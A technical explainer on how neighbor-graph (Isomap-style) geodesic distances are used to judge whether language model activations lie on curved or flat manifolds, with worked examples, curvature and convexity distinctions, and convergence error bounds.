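# How reliably neighbor-graph geodesics measure curvature in neural network activations

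## How is distance along a set of activations estimated from a neighbor graph?

A neighbor-graph geodesic estimates the distance between two data points along the curve or surface where the data lie. To compute one, an analyst links each point to a few nearby points, then adds up the lengths of the links along the shortest path between the two. The idea comes from manifold learning, a branch of statistics that looks for simple shapes in data with many coordinates. Its best-known use is in Isomap, an algorithm that Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford (2000) introduced in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*. Researchers who study the internals of language models now use the same estimate to judge whether a model stores information along curved or flat shapes.

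### Activations, manifolds and two kinds of distance

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). An activation of D numbers is a point in D-dimensional space, and D is called the ambient dimension. D was around 4,096 in *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026), which studied how three models with seven to eight billion parameters represent the characters they are prompted to play.

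Activations from many inputs form a cloud of points that may occupy very little of the activation space. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, represents the years 1900 to 1999. After isolating the part of each activation that represents the year, they found that the points lie along a single curve that bends through several dimensions.

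Such a curve is an example of a manifold, which is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue inside the activation space. Each small patch of a manifold resembles ordinary flat space. A manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. For the curve of years, d is 1 however large D is, because the year alone fixes the position. Researchers who say that activations lie near a manifold assume that each activation is close to some point on it, and they treat the remaining gap as noise. The procedure below returns distances for any finite set of points, even if this assumption is false.

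The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two points is the square root of the summed squared differences between their D coordinates, and it does not depend on the manifold. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on the manifold. Tenenbaum and colleagues illustrated the difference with the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet wound into a spiral. Two points on neighboring layers of the roll are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. The straight-line distance is never greater than the geodesic distance. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic (2017), in *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation*, note that the two distances agree for every pair of points only if the set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points.

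Comparing geodesic with straight-line distance matters because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions (or, in wider versions, as subspaces) that add together. Researchers rely on this hypothesis when they add a vector to an activation to change a model's behavior, or when they move along the straight line between two activations and expect something sensible halfway. Xu and colleagues argue that the activations for different characters lie on a curved surface, so straight-line operations misjudge both how similar two characters are and the route from one to the other. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) makes the same comparison for emotions. It concludes, more mildly, that the geometry is somewhat nonlinear but that a linear description approximates it well.

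### From points to graph distances

An analyst can't observe the manifold directly and has to estimate geodesic distances from N activations. The first step is to compute the straight-line distance between every pair, which gives about two million distances for the roughly 2,000 characters in *PersonaManifold*. Most of these are useless as estimates of geodesic distance, because a long straight line may cut across empty space. Short distances are more reliable because a smooth manifold is nearly flat over a small enough patch, so the straight line nearly follows it.

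So the analyst keeps only the short distances, by building a neighbor graph whose nodes are the data points. Under the radius rule, an edge joins any two points within a chosen distance r of each other. Under the k-nearest-neighbor rule, which gives a kNN graph, each point gets edges to its k closest points. A point may not be among the k closest points of its own neighbors. This happens to an outlier when its neighbors all have k points closer to them. The usual remedy is to keep an edge if either point selects the other. Tenenbaum and colleagues found k easier to set because it does not depend on the units of the data, but warned that it can mislead where the local dimension varies, so they used a radius for images of handwritten digits and k = 6 for images of a face.

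Each edge then gets a weight equal to its Euclidean length. Pairs of points without an edge start with an infinite distance, and any path between them must pass through other points. The graph distance between two points is the smallest total weight of any path that joins them.

Dijkstra's algorithm is a standard way of finding the shortest path through the graph. It gives the starting point a distance of zero and every other point a provisional distance of infinity. It then takes the unfinished point with the smallest provisional distance, makes that distance final, and checks whether going through this point would shorten the route to any of its neighbors. It repeats this until no reachable point is left. Running it from each point gives the distances between all pairs. The original Isomap paper instead used Floyd's algorithm, which tries every point as a possible stopover between every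 other pair and takes on the order of N³ operations. Scikit-learn's *Manifold learning*, the user guide of a popular Python library, puts Dijkstra's algorithm at about N²(k + log N), which is roughly a hundred times fewer for 2,000 points and ten neighbors. Both algorithms solve the graph exactly, so they give identical distances, and any error in the estimate comes from the graph's points and edges.

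### The distance ratio, worked by hand

The distance ratio R of two points is their geodesic distance divided by their straight-line distance. Geodesic distance can't be measured directly, so researchers estimate it with the graph distance. Xu and colleagues write the ratio as d_g/d_E. Zhao (2026), in *A Navigable Manifold of Hypothesized Consciousness-Spectrum States in Language Model Representations*, calls it "Geodesic–Euclidean Stretch" and treats values above 1 as a sign of non-Euclidean structure. With Euclidean edge weights, an estimated R cannot be below 1, because a chain of segments is at least as long as the straight line between its ends.

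Five evenly spaced points, A, B, C, D and E, lie in order from one end of a semicircle of radius 1 to the other. The semicircle is the manifold, with an intrinsic dimension of 1. The straight-line distance is 0.765 between adjacent points, 1.414 between points two steps apart (such as A and C), 1.848 between points three steps apart, and exactly 2, the diameter, between A and E.

Under the radius rule with r = 1, only the four shortest links qualify: AB, BC, CD and DE. Dijkstra's algorithm then gives distances from A of 0.765 to B, 1.53 to C, 2.30 to D and 3.06 to E. The true distance from A to E along the arc is π, or about 3.14, so the estimated R for the two ends is 3.06/2 = 1.53, against a true value of 3.14/2 = 1.57. The estimate is slightly low because each edge is a straight line, which is shorter than the arc it spans. With nine points instead of five and r still at 1, the estimated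 distance would remain 3.06, because the shortest path would skip every other point. With nine points and r reduced to 0.5, it would be 3.12.

The same five points give quite different answers under other rules:

| Neighbor rule | Shortest chain from A to E | Graph distance | Estimated R |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | none, the graph has no edges | infinite | undefined |
| r = 1 | A–B–C–D–E | 3.06 | 1.53 |
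| k = 2 | A–C–E | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| r = 1.5 | A–C–E | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| r = 1.9 | A–B–E or A–D–E | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| r = 2 | A–E | 2.00 | 1.00 |

In the row for k = 2, two extra edges from the ends of the curve shorten the path. B, C and D each connect to the point on either side. But A and E have neighbors on only one side, so C is the second-nearest point to each, and the graph connects both to it.

R also depends on the pair of points. For A and B, the true ratio is only 1.03, and the estimate is exactly 1 because a direct edge joins them. A data set of N points has N(N − 1)/2 ratios, one for each pair, and a single published figure summarizes them, such as by an average over sampled pairs or a range of percentiles. A sample with more distant pairs can have a different average on the same curve.

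### What Isomap was built to do

The last step of Isomap applies classical multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of distances into a map, to the graph distances. It squares every distance, subtracts row and column averages, and multiplies by −½. In matrix form this is B = −½ J D² J, where D² is the table of squared distances (D here is not the ambient dimension) and J is the matrix that subtracts the mean. If the distances came from points in flat space, B holds the inner products of those points' coordinates, measured from their common center. The method then finds the eigenvectors of B with the largest eigenvalues and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each scaled eigenvector gives the points' coordinates along one dimension of the map.

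Applying this to the five points with r = 1 gives a single nonzero eigenvalue, 5.86, and one coordinate per point: −1.53, −0.77, 0, 0.77 and 1.53. Isomap has unrolled the semicircle into a straight segment of length 3.06.

Isomap was designed to unroll curved data. In an earlier paper on the method, *Mapping a manifold of perceptual observations*, Tenenbaum set out to find flat coordinates that preserve distances along geodesic paths as closely as possible. The 2000 paper applied the finished algorithm to 698 images of a face, each a list of 4,096 pixel brightnesses, and recovered three coordinates. These correlated with the head's left-right pose (0.99), its up-down pose (0.90) and the direction of the light (0.92). In that setting curvature is an obstacle to finding useful coordinates, and Tenenbaum and colleagues did not set a value of R above which data count as curved. Trosset and Büyükbaş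 (2021), in *Rehabilitating Isomap*, describe the method as a way to represent geodesic structure in Euclidean space, and regard the graph distances as its original contribution and the final embedding as routine.

An analyst who wants R skips the embedding and uses the graph distances directly, so less error is tolerable. If every graph distance were 10% too long, the Isomap picture would be 10% larger but have the same shape, which wouldn't matter to someone looking for pose and lighting. But R would rise from 1.00 to 1.10 on perfectly flat data.

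### Choices the analyst makes

The most visible choice is k, the number of neighbors, and practice varies. Modell and colleagues used the smallest k that kept the graph connected, which was 10 for the years. Choi and Weber chose the k that best preserved local neighborhoods in the final map. Zhao tried k = 10, 15, 20 and 30 on sentence embeddings (one vector per sentence, from models built for that purpose) and found that the ratio fell as k rose. Scikit-learn's *Isomap* defaults to 5.

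A small k can leave the graph in several pieces with no path between them. Tenenbaum and colleagues advised deleting the few points cut off from the main body. Scikit-learn's *_isomap.py* instead issues a warning and adds edges between the pieces. A ratio computed afterwards may depend on edges that the neighbor rule never selected.

Sample size limits how short the edges can be. The Swiss roll in the original paper had 1,000 points and an intrinsic dimension of 2. *PersonaManifold* has about 2,000 points, but Xu and colleagues estimate its intrinsic dimension at 15 to 23, so its points are probably much sparser. The convergence theorems address how many points are enough.

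Most studies also transform the activations before building the graph. Xu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, to reduce about 4,096 coordinates to between 200 and 500. Modell and colleagues rescaled the GPT-2 activations to length one, and Zhao did the same with the sentence embeddings. This rescaling matters for studying curvature because it puts every point on the surface of a sphere, which is curved regardless of what the model does. The relative scale of the coordinates also affects which points count as near, and the scikit-learn guide advises putting all coordinates on the same scale.

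Edge weights also affect the estimate, though they are easier to overlook. Xu and colleagues give a step more weight in directions along which nearby activations seldom vary, instead of using its plain Euclidean length. The path length and the straight-line distance are therefore in different units, and their ratio need not be 1 even for flat data. Choi and Weber depart further from the standard method. The nodes of their graph are emotions, 20 for one model and 16 for another, and by default the distance between two emotions is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell their activations apart. The length of a path through that graph is a sum of accuracies, not a distance in activation space.

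Distance can also be estimated without a neighbor graph. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes first fitting a smooth surface to the activations. To measure the distance between two concepts, the procedure divides the line between them in the surface's coordinates into 150 equal steps, maps these back into a 64-dimensional activation space, and adds up the distances between consecutive points. The estimate is only as good as the fitted surface, and the line in those coordinates may not be the shortest path along it.

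## What would a ratio above one show if it were measured exactly?

With unlimited activations and a perfect estimator, R would be exact. For any set that contains its own boundary, R would then equal 1 if the straight segment between two points stayed inside the set and exceed 1 if any of the segment fell outside.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion. It estimates such ratios for activations related to concepts like wealth-seeking, using a learned measure of distance instead of a neighbor graph, and treats consistent deviations from 1 as "rejecting the linearity hypothesis". *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) states the usual intuition that the two distances coincide on flat surfaces and differ on curved ones. This intuition fails for flat surfaces with holes, where the distances can also differ, and "curved" has two meanings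 that R doesn't distinguish.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic curvature

Extrinsic curvature is how a set bends in the space around it. Intrinsic curvature can be detected from distances measured within the set alone. *Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a sheet of paper, which has extrinsic but no intrinsic curvature when folded, because distances along the paper stay the same. The same is true of a sheet rolled into a Swiss roll.

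Gaussian curvature measures the intrinsic curvature of a surface in three-dimensional space. At each point, it is the product of the curvatures in the two directions where the surface bends most and least. A Swiss roll bends in one direction and is straight in the other, so its Gaussian curvature is zero. A sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r in every direction, so its Gaussian curvature is 1/r². Gauss proved in 1827 that this product depends only on distances within the surface. In higher dimensions, geometers measure the Gaussian curvature of two-dimensional slices through each point and call the results sectional curvatures. A manifold is intrinsically flat if all its sectional curvatures are zero.

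A curve never has intrinsic curvature, because it can be straightened without changing any distance along it. This is true of the curve of years in GPT-2 and of the curve in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which examines how a language model counts the characters in a line of text. The counts lie along a one-dimensional curve that "ripples" through several dimensions, which the paper explains as a compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinguishable. The rippling is entirely extrinsic, although it matters to how the model works.

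Flat surfaces can also bend in more ways in activation space than in three dimensions. Trosset and Büyükbaş write that a flat manifold can curve in at most one principal direction at any point. This is true of surfaces in three-dimensional space but false in four dimensions, where the flat torus is a counterexample. It is made up of every combination of a point on one circle with a point on another, where the two circles lie in planes that share no direction. It bends in two independent directions but has zero intrinsic curvature everywhere. Bending in many directions is therefore weak evidence of intrinsic curvature when D is in the thousands.

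### Three shapes with the same ratio

The ends of the semicircle in the earlier example have a true R of π/2, or about 1.57. Two very different shapes give the same value:

| Pair of points | Geodesic distance | Straight-line distance | R | Extrinsic curvature | Intrinsic curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of a semicircle of radius 1 | π | 2 | 1.57 | yes | no |
| Opposite rim points of a round hole of radius 1 in a flat plane | π | 2 | 1.57 | no | no |
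| Antipodal points on a sphere of radius 1 | π | 2 | 1.57 | yes | yes |

In the holed plane, the straight segment between opposite points on the rim crosses the hole, so the shortest permitted path follows half the rim. R is closer to 1 for points farther from the hole. For two points on opposite sides, each 2 units from the center, the shortest path runs straight to the rim, follows it briefly and then runs straight again. Its length is 4.51 against a straight-line distance of 4, so R is 1.13. If the segment between two points misses the hole, R is exactly 1. The average over all pairs would still be above 1, although the plane is flat.

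### Holes, corners and the size of R

An exact R above 1 therefore shows that the set is not convex. Bent curves and surfaces are not convex, but neither are flat sheets with a hole, a gap or a notch in the edge.

Corners also raise R above one. Baader, Studer and Züst (2019), in *Distortion of spheres and surfaces in space*, consider two straight rays that meet at a point. R is largest for two points, one on each ray, that are equally far from the corner, where it equals 1/sin(θ/2) for rays separated by an angle θ. For perpendicular rays this is √2, or about 1.41. Activations would form this shape if a model encoded two concepts as perpendicular directions and each input involved only one of them. R would then reach 1.41 even though each concept had its own straight direction, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

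Mathematicians call the largest R over all pairs in a set its distortion. Baader and colleagues prove several lower limits on distortion that depend on the set's overall shape. For example, if a closed set contains loops that cannot shrink to a point within it, and one of these loops is the shortest, some pair must have an R of at least π/2, or about 1.57. Every closed curve has at least this distortion, and only a round circle has exactly this distortion. A straight cylinder also has a distortion of π/2, even though it has no intrinsic curvature. If a closed set encloses an empty region, as a sphere does, the lower limit is π/(2√2), or about 1.11.

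The size of R is a poor guide to the amount of intrinsic curvature. A Swiss roll has no intrinsic curvature, but if its layers are 0.1 apart, two points on adjacent layers at a radius of about 1 can have an R of about 66. On a small patch of a sphere where points are at most 30 degrees apart as seen from the sphere's center, R never exceeds 1.012, although the patch is as intrinsically curved as the whole sphere.

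### Vectors scaled to unit length

If activations scaled to length one fill the sphere on which they lie, R depends only on the angle θ between two vectors. The geodesic distance is θ in radians and the straight-line distance is 2 sin(θ/2), so

R = θ / (2 sin(θ/2)).

The formula gives 1.05 at 60 degrees, 1.11 for orthogonal vectors and 1.57 for opposite vectors, which is the maximum because the ratio rises with the angle. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so data spread evenly over the sphere would have an average R close to 1.11 whatever the model had learned. Zhao reports averages of about 1.82 for unit-length sentence embeddings. These exceed the maximum for a filled sphere, so they must also reflect gaps or further bending in the data, or estimation error.

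Scaling can create curvature in data that had none. For example, every pair of points on the straight segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1) has an R of exactly 1. After scaling, the points lie on a quarter of a circle, and R for the two ends is 1.11. A flat two-dimensional sheet that misses the origin becomes part of an ordinary sphere, so it also acquires intrinsic curvature. An analyst who finds R above 1 in scaled data should therefore check whether R is also above 1 in the unscaled activations.

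The model itself may do the scaling. Many language models normalize activations between processing steps, often with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that, apart from a small constant for numerical stability, this rescales every nonzero vector to lie on a sphere of radius √D centered at the origin. LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates and then does the same within the remaining D − 1 dimensions. Both methods usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, which stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. Activations recorded just after either step lie on a curved surface even if the researcher never rescales them.

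### Why convexity matters for maps but not for distances

Tenenbaum and colleagues guaranteed that Isomap would recover the structure of manifolds with the intrinsic geometry of a convex region of flat space. Many later researchers concluded that the whole method requires convexity. Trosset and Büyükbaş argue that this conclusion confuses two steps of Isomap, estimating distances and then drawing a map.

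Part of the confusion came from the original convergence proof, which assumed a "geodesically convex" manifold. This meant only that any two points are joined by a path on the manifold whose length equals the geodesic distance between them. Every compact, connected manifold has this property. For a set of points in space, compact means that the set is bounded and contains its limit points. Trosset and Büyükbaş therefore prove convergence without the assumption. On their account, the path around a hole is the correct geodesic, so an R of 1.57 across the hole is not an error.

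A faithful flat map does require the flat region to be convex. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) notes that Isomap is known to fail when it isn't. Paths around a hole are longer than straight lines across it, so fitting their lengths on a flat map stretches the hole and warps the area around it.

Budninskiy, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Parallel Transport Unfolding*, demonstrated this with 888 images of the letter A at different rotations and sizes. Isomap laid out the full set much as their method did. When they removed some of the images, Isomap's layout changed greatly, while theirs only gained a gap where those images had been.

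Budninskiy and colleagues say that Isomap overestimates distances around such a gap, whereas Trosset and Büyükbaş regard Isomap's distances as correct. They disagree about which set the distances should describe. The lengths of paths around the gap are correct for a set that really lacks those images, but too long for the set of all possible rotations and sizes.

The same question arises with language models, because researchers choose the prompts. A gap in the sampled activations may mean that the model never produces activations there, or only that nobody tried prompts that would produce them. An exact R for the sampled region would exceed 1 either way, so it is worth trying prompts that might fill the gap before interpreting the ratio.

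### What would reveal intrinsic curvature

Evidence of intrinsic curvature must come from comparing geodesic distances with one another, since straight-line distances also depend on how the set bends in the space around it. One test is whether points can be arranged in a flat space of any dimension so that the straight-line distances between them equal all the geodesic distances. Such an arrangement exists exactly when the matrix B from Isomap's last step has no negative eigenvalues. The semicircle passes this test because its geodesic distances match those along a straight segment.

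Four evenly spaced points on a circle of circumference 4 cannot be placed in flat space without changing some of their distances along the circle. Call the points A, B, C and D in order, so that neighbors are 1 apart and opposite points are 2 apart. In flat space, B would have to be the midpoint of A and C, because it is 1 from each and they are 2 apart. D would have to be the same midpoint for the same reason, but B and D are 2 apart. The matrix of squared distances, double-centered and multiplied by −1/2, has eigenvalues 2, 2, 0 and −1.

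Failing the test does not establish intrinsic curvature, because points on a loop or around a hole in a flat sheet can fail it too. Trosset and Büyükbaş ran the test on 200 points spaced evenly around a closed curve, which has no intrinsic curvature, and found 99 negative eigenvalues. The result was identical for a circle and a thin rectangle of the same perimeter, because distances along the two curves are the same.

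Triangles provide more local evidence. *Asymptotically Normal Estimation of Local Latent Network Curvature* (2022) uses the median of a triangle whose sides are geodesics, meaning the distance from one corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. In flat space, if that side has length a and the others have lengths b and c, the median m satisfies

m² = (2b² + 2c² − a²) / 4.

A median longer than the flat formula gives indicates positive curvature, as on a sphere, and a shorter one indicates negative curvature, as on a saddle. For example, on a sphere of radius 1, a triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator 90 degrees apart has sides of length 1.57. The flat formula gives a median of 1.36, but the true median is 1.57. On an unbroken rolled sheet, the formula would be exact. *Manify* (2025), a Python library for non-Euclidean data, includes a version of this calculation for graphs.

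Holes can also cause errors in this test. Three evenly spaced points on a circle of circumference 3 form a triangle with sides of 1 and a median of 1.5, compared with 0.87 in flat space. This looks like strong positive curvature, but a circle has no intrinsic curvature. Triangles that are small compared with any hole avoid the problem, but curvature changes their medians less. On a sphere of radius 1, a triangle with sides of 0.5 has medians only 1.1% longer than in flat space, so an error of a few percent in the graph distances could hide the difference.

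Volume is another source of evidence. On a sphere of radius 1, the region within a geodesic distance of 1 from a point has an area of 2.89, compared with 3.14 on a flat plane. *An Intrinsic Approach to Scalar-Curvature Estimation for Point Clouds* (2023) estimates how this shortfall grows with distance and uses it to calculate the scalar curvature, which combines the sectional curvatures at a point into one number. The method's only input is a table of geodesic distances, which can come from a neighbor graph, but it also has to estimate the intrinsic dimension and density of the data. An edge or a hole can also reduce a region's volume, so the clearest evidence would come from points far from both.

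## When do graph distances converge to true geodesic distances?

Graph distances converge to geodesic distances as the sample points fill in the manifold and the graph's edges become short, as long as the edges shrink more slowly than the gaps between the points. Bernstein, de Silva, Langford and Tenenbaum proved a theorem of this kind in 2000 to support Isomap, and later work has weakened its conditions and sharpened its error bounds. The theorem also bounds the error for a finite sample, but the bound depends on properties of the manifold that an analyst usually can't observe.

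### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem compares the geodesic distance d_M with the graph distance d_G for every pair of sample points. It assumes the radius rule and Euclidean edge weights. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning*, by Arias-Castro and Chau, gives it in this form:

(1 − Cε/r) d_G ≤ d_M ≤ (1 + Cr²) d_G

Here r is the radius within which the graph joins two points, and the covering radius ε is the greatest distance from any point of the manifold to its nearest sample point. The constant C depends on the manifold but not on the sample. The left-hand inequality limits how far the graph distance can exceed the true distance, and the right-hand one limits how far it can fall short. Both errors vanish if r and ε/r both go to zero.

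The manifold must be compact and smooth enough for its curvature to have a maximum. The ratio ε/r must be below a threshold, and r must be small compared with the manifold's reach, which is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single closest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its center is equally close to every point on the circle. Two parallel flat sheets 0.1 apart have a reach of 0.05, because a point halfway between them has a closest point on each. A Swiss roll with closely spaced layers therefore has a small reach even if it bends gently.

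Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier (2019), in *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration*, write the reach τ into the bound. If r < τ, and ε is measured along the manifold, then

1 − c(r/τ)² ≤ d_G/d_M ≤ 1 + cε/r,

where c is the same for all manifolds. In this version, everything that depends on the manifold's shape enters through τ and ε.

The original result also required geodesic convexity. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic replaced this with the weaker condition that the shortest paths on the set have limited curvature. They also proved, without an error rate, that every shortest path in the graph stays near some shortest path on the set if r and ε/r are small enough. This second result requires no smoothness. It applies to any compact set on which points that are close in space are also close along the set, so the set can have corners and holes.

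### Zigzags make paths too long

A path through the graph can turn only at data points, which rarely lie exactly on the true geodesic, so it weaves from side to side. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic limit the extra length by constructing one particular path:

1. Take a geodesic of length a, longer than r, and cut it into equal pieces no longer than r/2. This requires at most 2a/r cuts.
2. Replace each cut with the nearest sample point, which is at most ε away. Neighboring points in the new path are then at most r/2 + 2ε apart.
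3. If ε ≤ r/4, that distance is at most r, so the graph contains every edge of the new path.
4. Moving a cut by ε adds at most ε to the piece on each side of it, or 2ε in total. All the cuts together add at most 4εa/r.

The shortest path in the graph can't be longer than this one, so

d_G ≤ (1 + 4ε/r) d_M.

The argument doesn't use curvature, so the bound is the same for a flat sheet and a sphere. At ε = r/4, the bound allows a graph distance twice the true one, and it guarantees an excess of at most 5% only if ε is at most r/80.

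On a flat convex set, the only error comes from graph paths that zigzag between sample points. A path that bends makes the estimated R larger than its true value of 1, so the average R over any finite sample will exceed 1 unless the graph joins every pair of points directly or the points happen to line up.

If the points lie exactly on a one-dimensional curve and edges join only points that are close together along it, paths can't zigzag, so the graph distance never exceeds the true geodesic distance. Paths along the curve of years in GPT-2 would not zigzag if the activations had no noise around the curve.

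### A sharper bound for sets that unroll flat

The bound above is loose because it counts every displacement as added length. Moving a cut forward along the path lengthens one piece and shortens the next, so the two effects largely cancel. Sideways displacement adds a little length. Suppose the points of a path are one unit apart along a straight line but lie alternately 0.2 units to its left and right. Each edge then has length √(1 + 0.4²), or 1.077, so the path is 7.7% too long. Halving the displacement cuts the excess to about a quarter, so with points 0.1 units to either side, the path is 2.0% too long.

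Arias-Castro and colleagues prove a bound on the excess of order (ε/r)², instead of ε/r, for any manifold that can be flattened into a convex region of flat space without changing distances along it. An unbroken Swiss roll qualifies, but a sphere or a sheet with a hole does not. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic wrote that they did not know whether the improvement extends to other curved sets.

### Chords make paths too short

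On a curved manifold, each edge is a chord that cuts across the bend. On a circle of radius ρ, the chord of an arc of length s is

2ρ sin(s/2ρ) ≈ s(1 − s²/24ρ²).

Bernstein and colleagues showed that if a curve never bends more sharply than a circle of radius ρ, the chord of any arc of length s ≤ πρ is at least as long as the chord of an equally long arc of that circle. Trosset and Büyükbaş give a short proof that starts at the middle of the arc and follows the curve outward. After a distance t, the curve's direction has turned by at most t/ρ, so the curve still advances in its original direction by at least cos(t/ρ) per unit of length. Adding up this progress over both halves of the arc gives at least 2ρ sin(s/2ρ), which is the length of the circle's chord, and the curve's chord must be at least that long.

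For the five-point semicircle with r = 1, the formula predicts a shortfall of 2.6%, which matches the error in the earlier worked example. With nine points and r = 0.5, each edge spans half as much of the arc and the shortfall drops to 0.6%.

No edge is longer than r, so the shortfall for a whole path is of order r²/ρ². The proof by Arias-Castro and Le Gouic gives

d_M ≤ (1 + 0.2r²/ρ²) d_G,

provided that r is at most ρ/3 and below a further limit related to the reach. The further limit is necessary because a short chord implies a short arc only if the manifold does not come back close to itself. If it does, the graph may contain short-circuit edges, and the shortfall can be much greater.

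At r = ρ/3, the largest radius the result allows, graph distances can be at most about 2% too short, but the conditions for the zigzag bound allow distances that are 100% too long. An analyst who meets both sets of conditions therefore has a much tighter limit on underestimates of R than on overestimates.

### Choosing the radius

A smaller r reduces the chord error but gives the path more chances to zigzag. Leaving out the constants, the two errors add up to about

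ε/r + r².

The total error is close to its minimum when the two terms are equal, which happens when r³ = ε. The best r is therefore proportional to ε^(1/3), and each error is of order ε^(2/3).

If ρ = 1, ε = 0.001 and the manifold does not come close to itself, the sum of the error bounds 4ε/r and 0.2r² is smallest at an r of about 0.22. Graph distances can then be at most 1.8% too long or 0.9% too short. Reducing the error tenfold requires an ε about 32 times smaller, and the number of points needed for that rises steeply with the intrinsic dimension.

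For manifolds isometric to a convex flat region, the errors to balance are (ε/r)² and r², so the best r is proportional to ε^(1/2) and the error is of order ε. Arias-Castro and Chau point out that, in either case, finding the best r in principle requires knowing ε.

These bounds are for the radius rule, but most of the activation studies described so far fix the number of neighbors k. Bernstein and colleagues also analyzed kNN graphs, which Trosset and Büyükbaş describe as the more complicated case. Edges in a kNN graph are about as long as the typical gap between points times a factor that depends on k, so if an analyst collects more activations but leaves k at 10, the edges and gaps shrink in proportion. The chord error disappears, but ε/r goes to zero only if k grows with the sample, so with k fixed the theorem does not imply that the zigzag error disappears too.

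### Measuring distance on a rebuilt surface

Reconstructing the surface from the sample and measuring shortest paths on it can be more accurate than using a neighbor graph. Arias-Castro and Chau prove that this approach can achieve a relative error of order ε². The reconstruction may be a mesh of flat triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) with data points at the corners. A path on a mesh can cross the inside of a triangle, so it does not have to zigzag between data points. The small remaining error comes from replacing a curved surface with flat pieces about ε across.

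| Method | Type of manifold | Best r | Relative error | Error after halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor graph | any smooth compact manifold | ∝ ε^(1/3) | ε^(2/3) | 63% of before |
| Neighbor graph | isometric to a convex flat region | ∝ ε^(1/2) | ε | 50% of before |
| Reconstructed surface | any smooth compact manifold | not used | ε² | 25% of before |

No method can guarantee a relative error smaller than order ε², even for manifolds that unroll flat. Arias-Castro and Chau prove this with two curves that pass through the same points, spaced ε apart. One is a straight segment. The other bulges slightly between each point and the next, with a height proportional to ε² so that its curvature stays within a fixed limit. Each bulge adds a length of order ε³ to a piece of length ε, so the second curve is longer by a fraction of order ε². Any method must give the same answer for both curves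 because it sees the same sample, so its error on at least one of them is at least half the difference. The same construction works for surfaces, with the ripples running in one direction. No method can therefore distinguish an R of exactly 1 from an R slightly above 1.

The reconstruction in their main proof is, in their words, "utterly impractical". They consider every smooth surface of the right dimension that passes through the data points and on which those points leave no gap larger than ε. They then pick one whose reach is at least half the largest possible. The true surface is one of the candidates, so the chosen surface has at least half the true surface's reach. Two such surfaces through the same dense sample are at most a distance of order ε² apart, so distances along them agree to the same order. The proof shows only that a suitable surface exists. It relies on the axiom of choice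 and gives no procedure for searching the infinite set of candidates.

Arias-Castro and Chau also describe a workable alternative, the tangential Delaunay complex. This method uses nearby points to estimate the tangent space at each data point, the flat d-dimensional space that touches the manifold there. It then builds the mesh from groups of neighboring points that fit these tangent spaces, and removes thin or inconsistent pieces with small random adjustments. In theory, it achieves the same ε² rate away from the manifold's edges. It still requires a lower limit on the reach, and the theory covers only points that lie exactly on the manifold.

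The paper tests the mesh algorithm on spheres, tori and Swiss rolls with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 points before thinning. On the sphere, each radius tried for the neighbor graph was the best one at some sample size, but the mesh was more accurate than even the best radius. All the surfaces were two-dimensional and in three-dimensional space, and one setting of the algorithm came from prior knowledge of the true surface. The paper also warns that finding exact shortest paths on a large mesh may take too long. These experiments are very different from the case in *PersonaManifold*, where the estimated intrinsic dimension is much higher.

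### Unfolding the path instead

Budninskiy and colleagues keep the neighbor graph but correct the length of each path after finding it. Their method, parallel transport unfolding, takes its name from the geometric rule for carrying a direction along a surface without turning it. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the tangent space at each data point from its neighbors.
2. For every edge of the graph, find the rotation or reflection that best aligns the tangent spaces at its two ends.
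3. Follow the shortest path through the graph. Project each edge onto the local tangent space, use the alignments to carry it back to the starting point's tangent space, and attach it to the end of the previous edge.
4. Measure the straight line between the two ends of this unfolded path. Repeat in the opposite direction and average the results.

On flat data, the unfolded path is an exact copy of the original, including its zigzags. The method measures only the straight-line distance between the path's ends, so the estimate equals the true distance no matter how irregular the sample is, provided each point has enough neighbors to determine its tangent space.

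The improvement can also be large on curved data. For points on a spherical cap, unfolding reduced the average error from 5.6% with ordinary graph distances to 0.046%. In another test, where the points filled a doughnut-shaped region of flat three-dimensional space, Isomap's map had an average relative error of 40.6%, compared with 0.06% for the new method.

Most of the difference in the second test comes from the hole. Graph paths go around it, while unfolding estimates the distance straight across. For opposite points on the rim of the round hole discussed earlier, unfolding would give an R of 1 instead of 1.57. The value of 1 is more accurate only if the hole is a gap in the sampling.

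Unfolding also requires the analyst to supply the intrinsic dimension and enough data to estimate the tangent spaces well. A gap in the data is harmless only if the missing part of the manifold has little intrinsic curvature, because the samples don't show how the surface bends there. Small alignment errors also accumulate along a path with many edges. Projecting an edge onto a tangent space can shorten it, so the estimated R can even fall below 1. Budninskiy and colleagues offer a correction that restores each edge's length, but advise against it for very noisy data.

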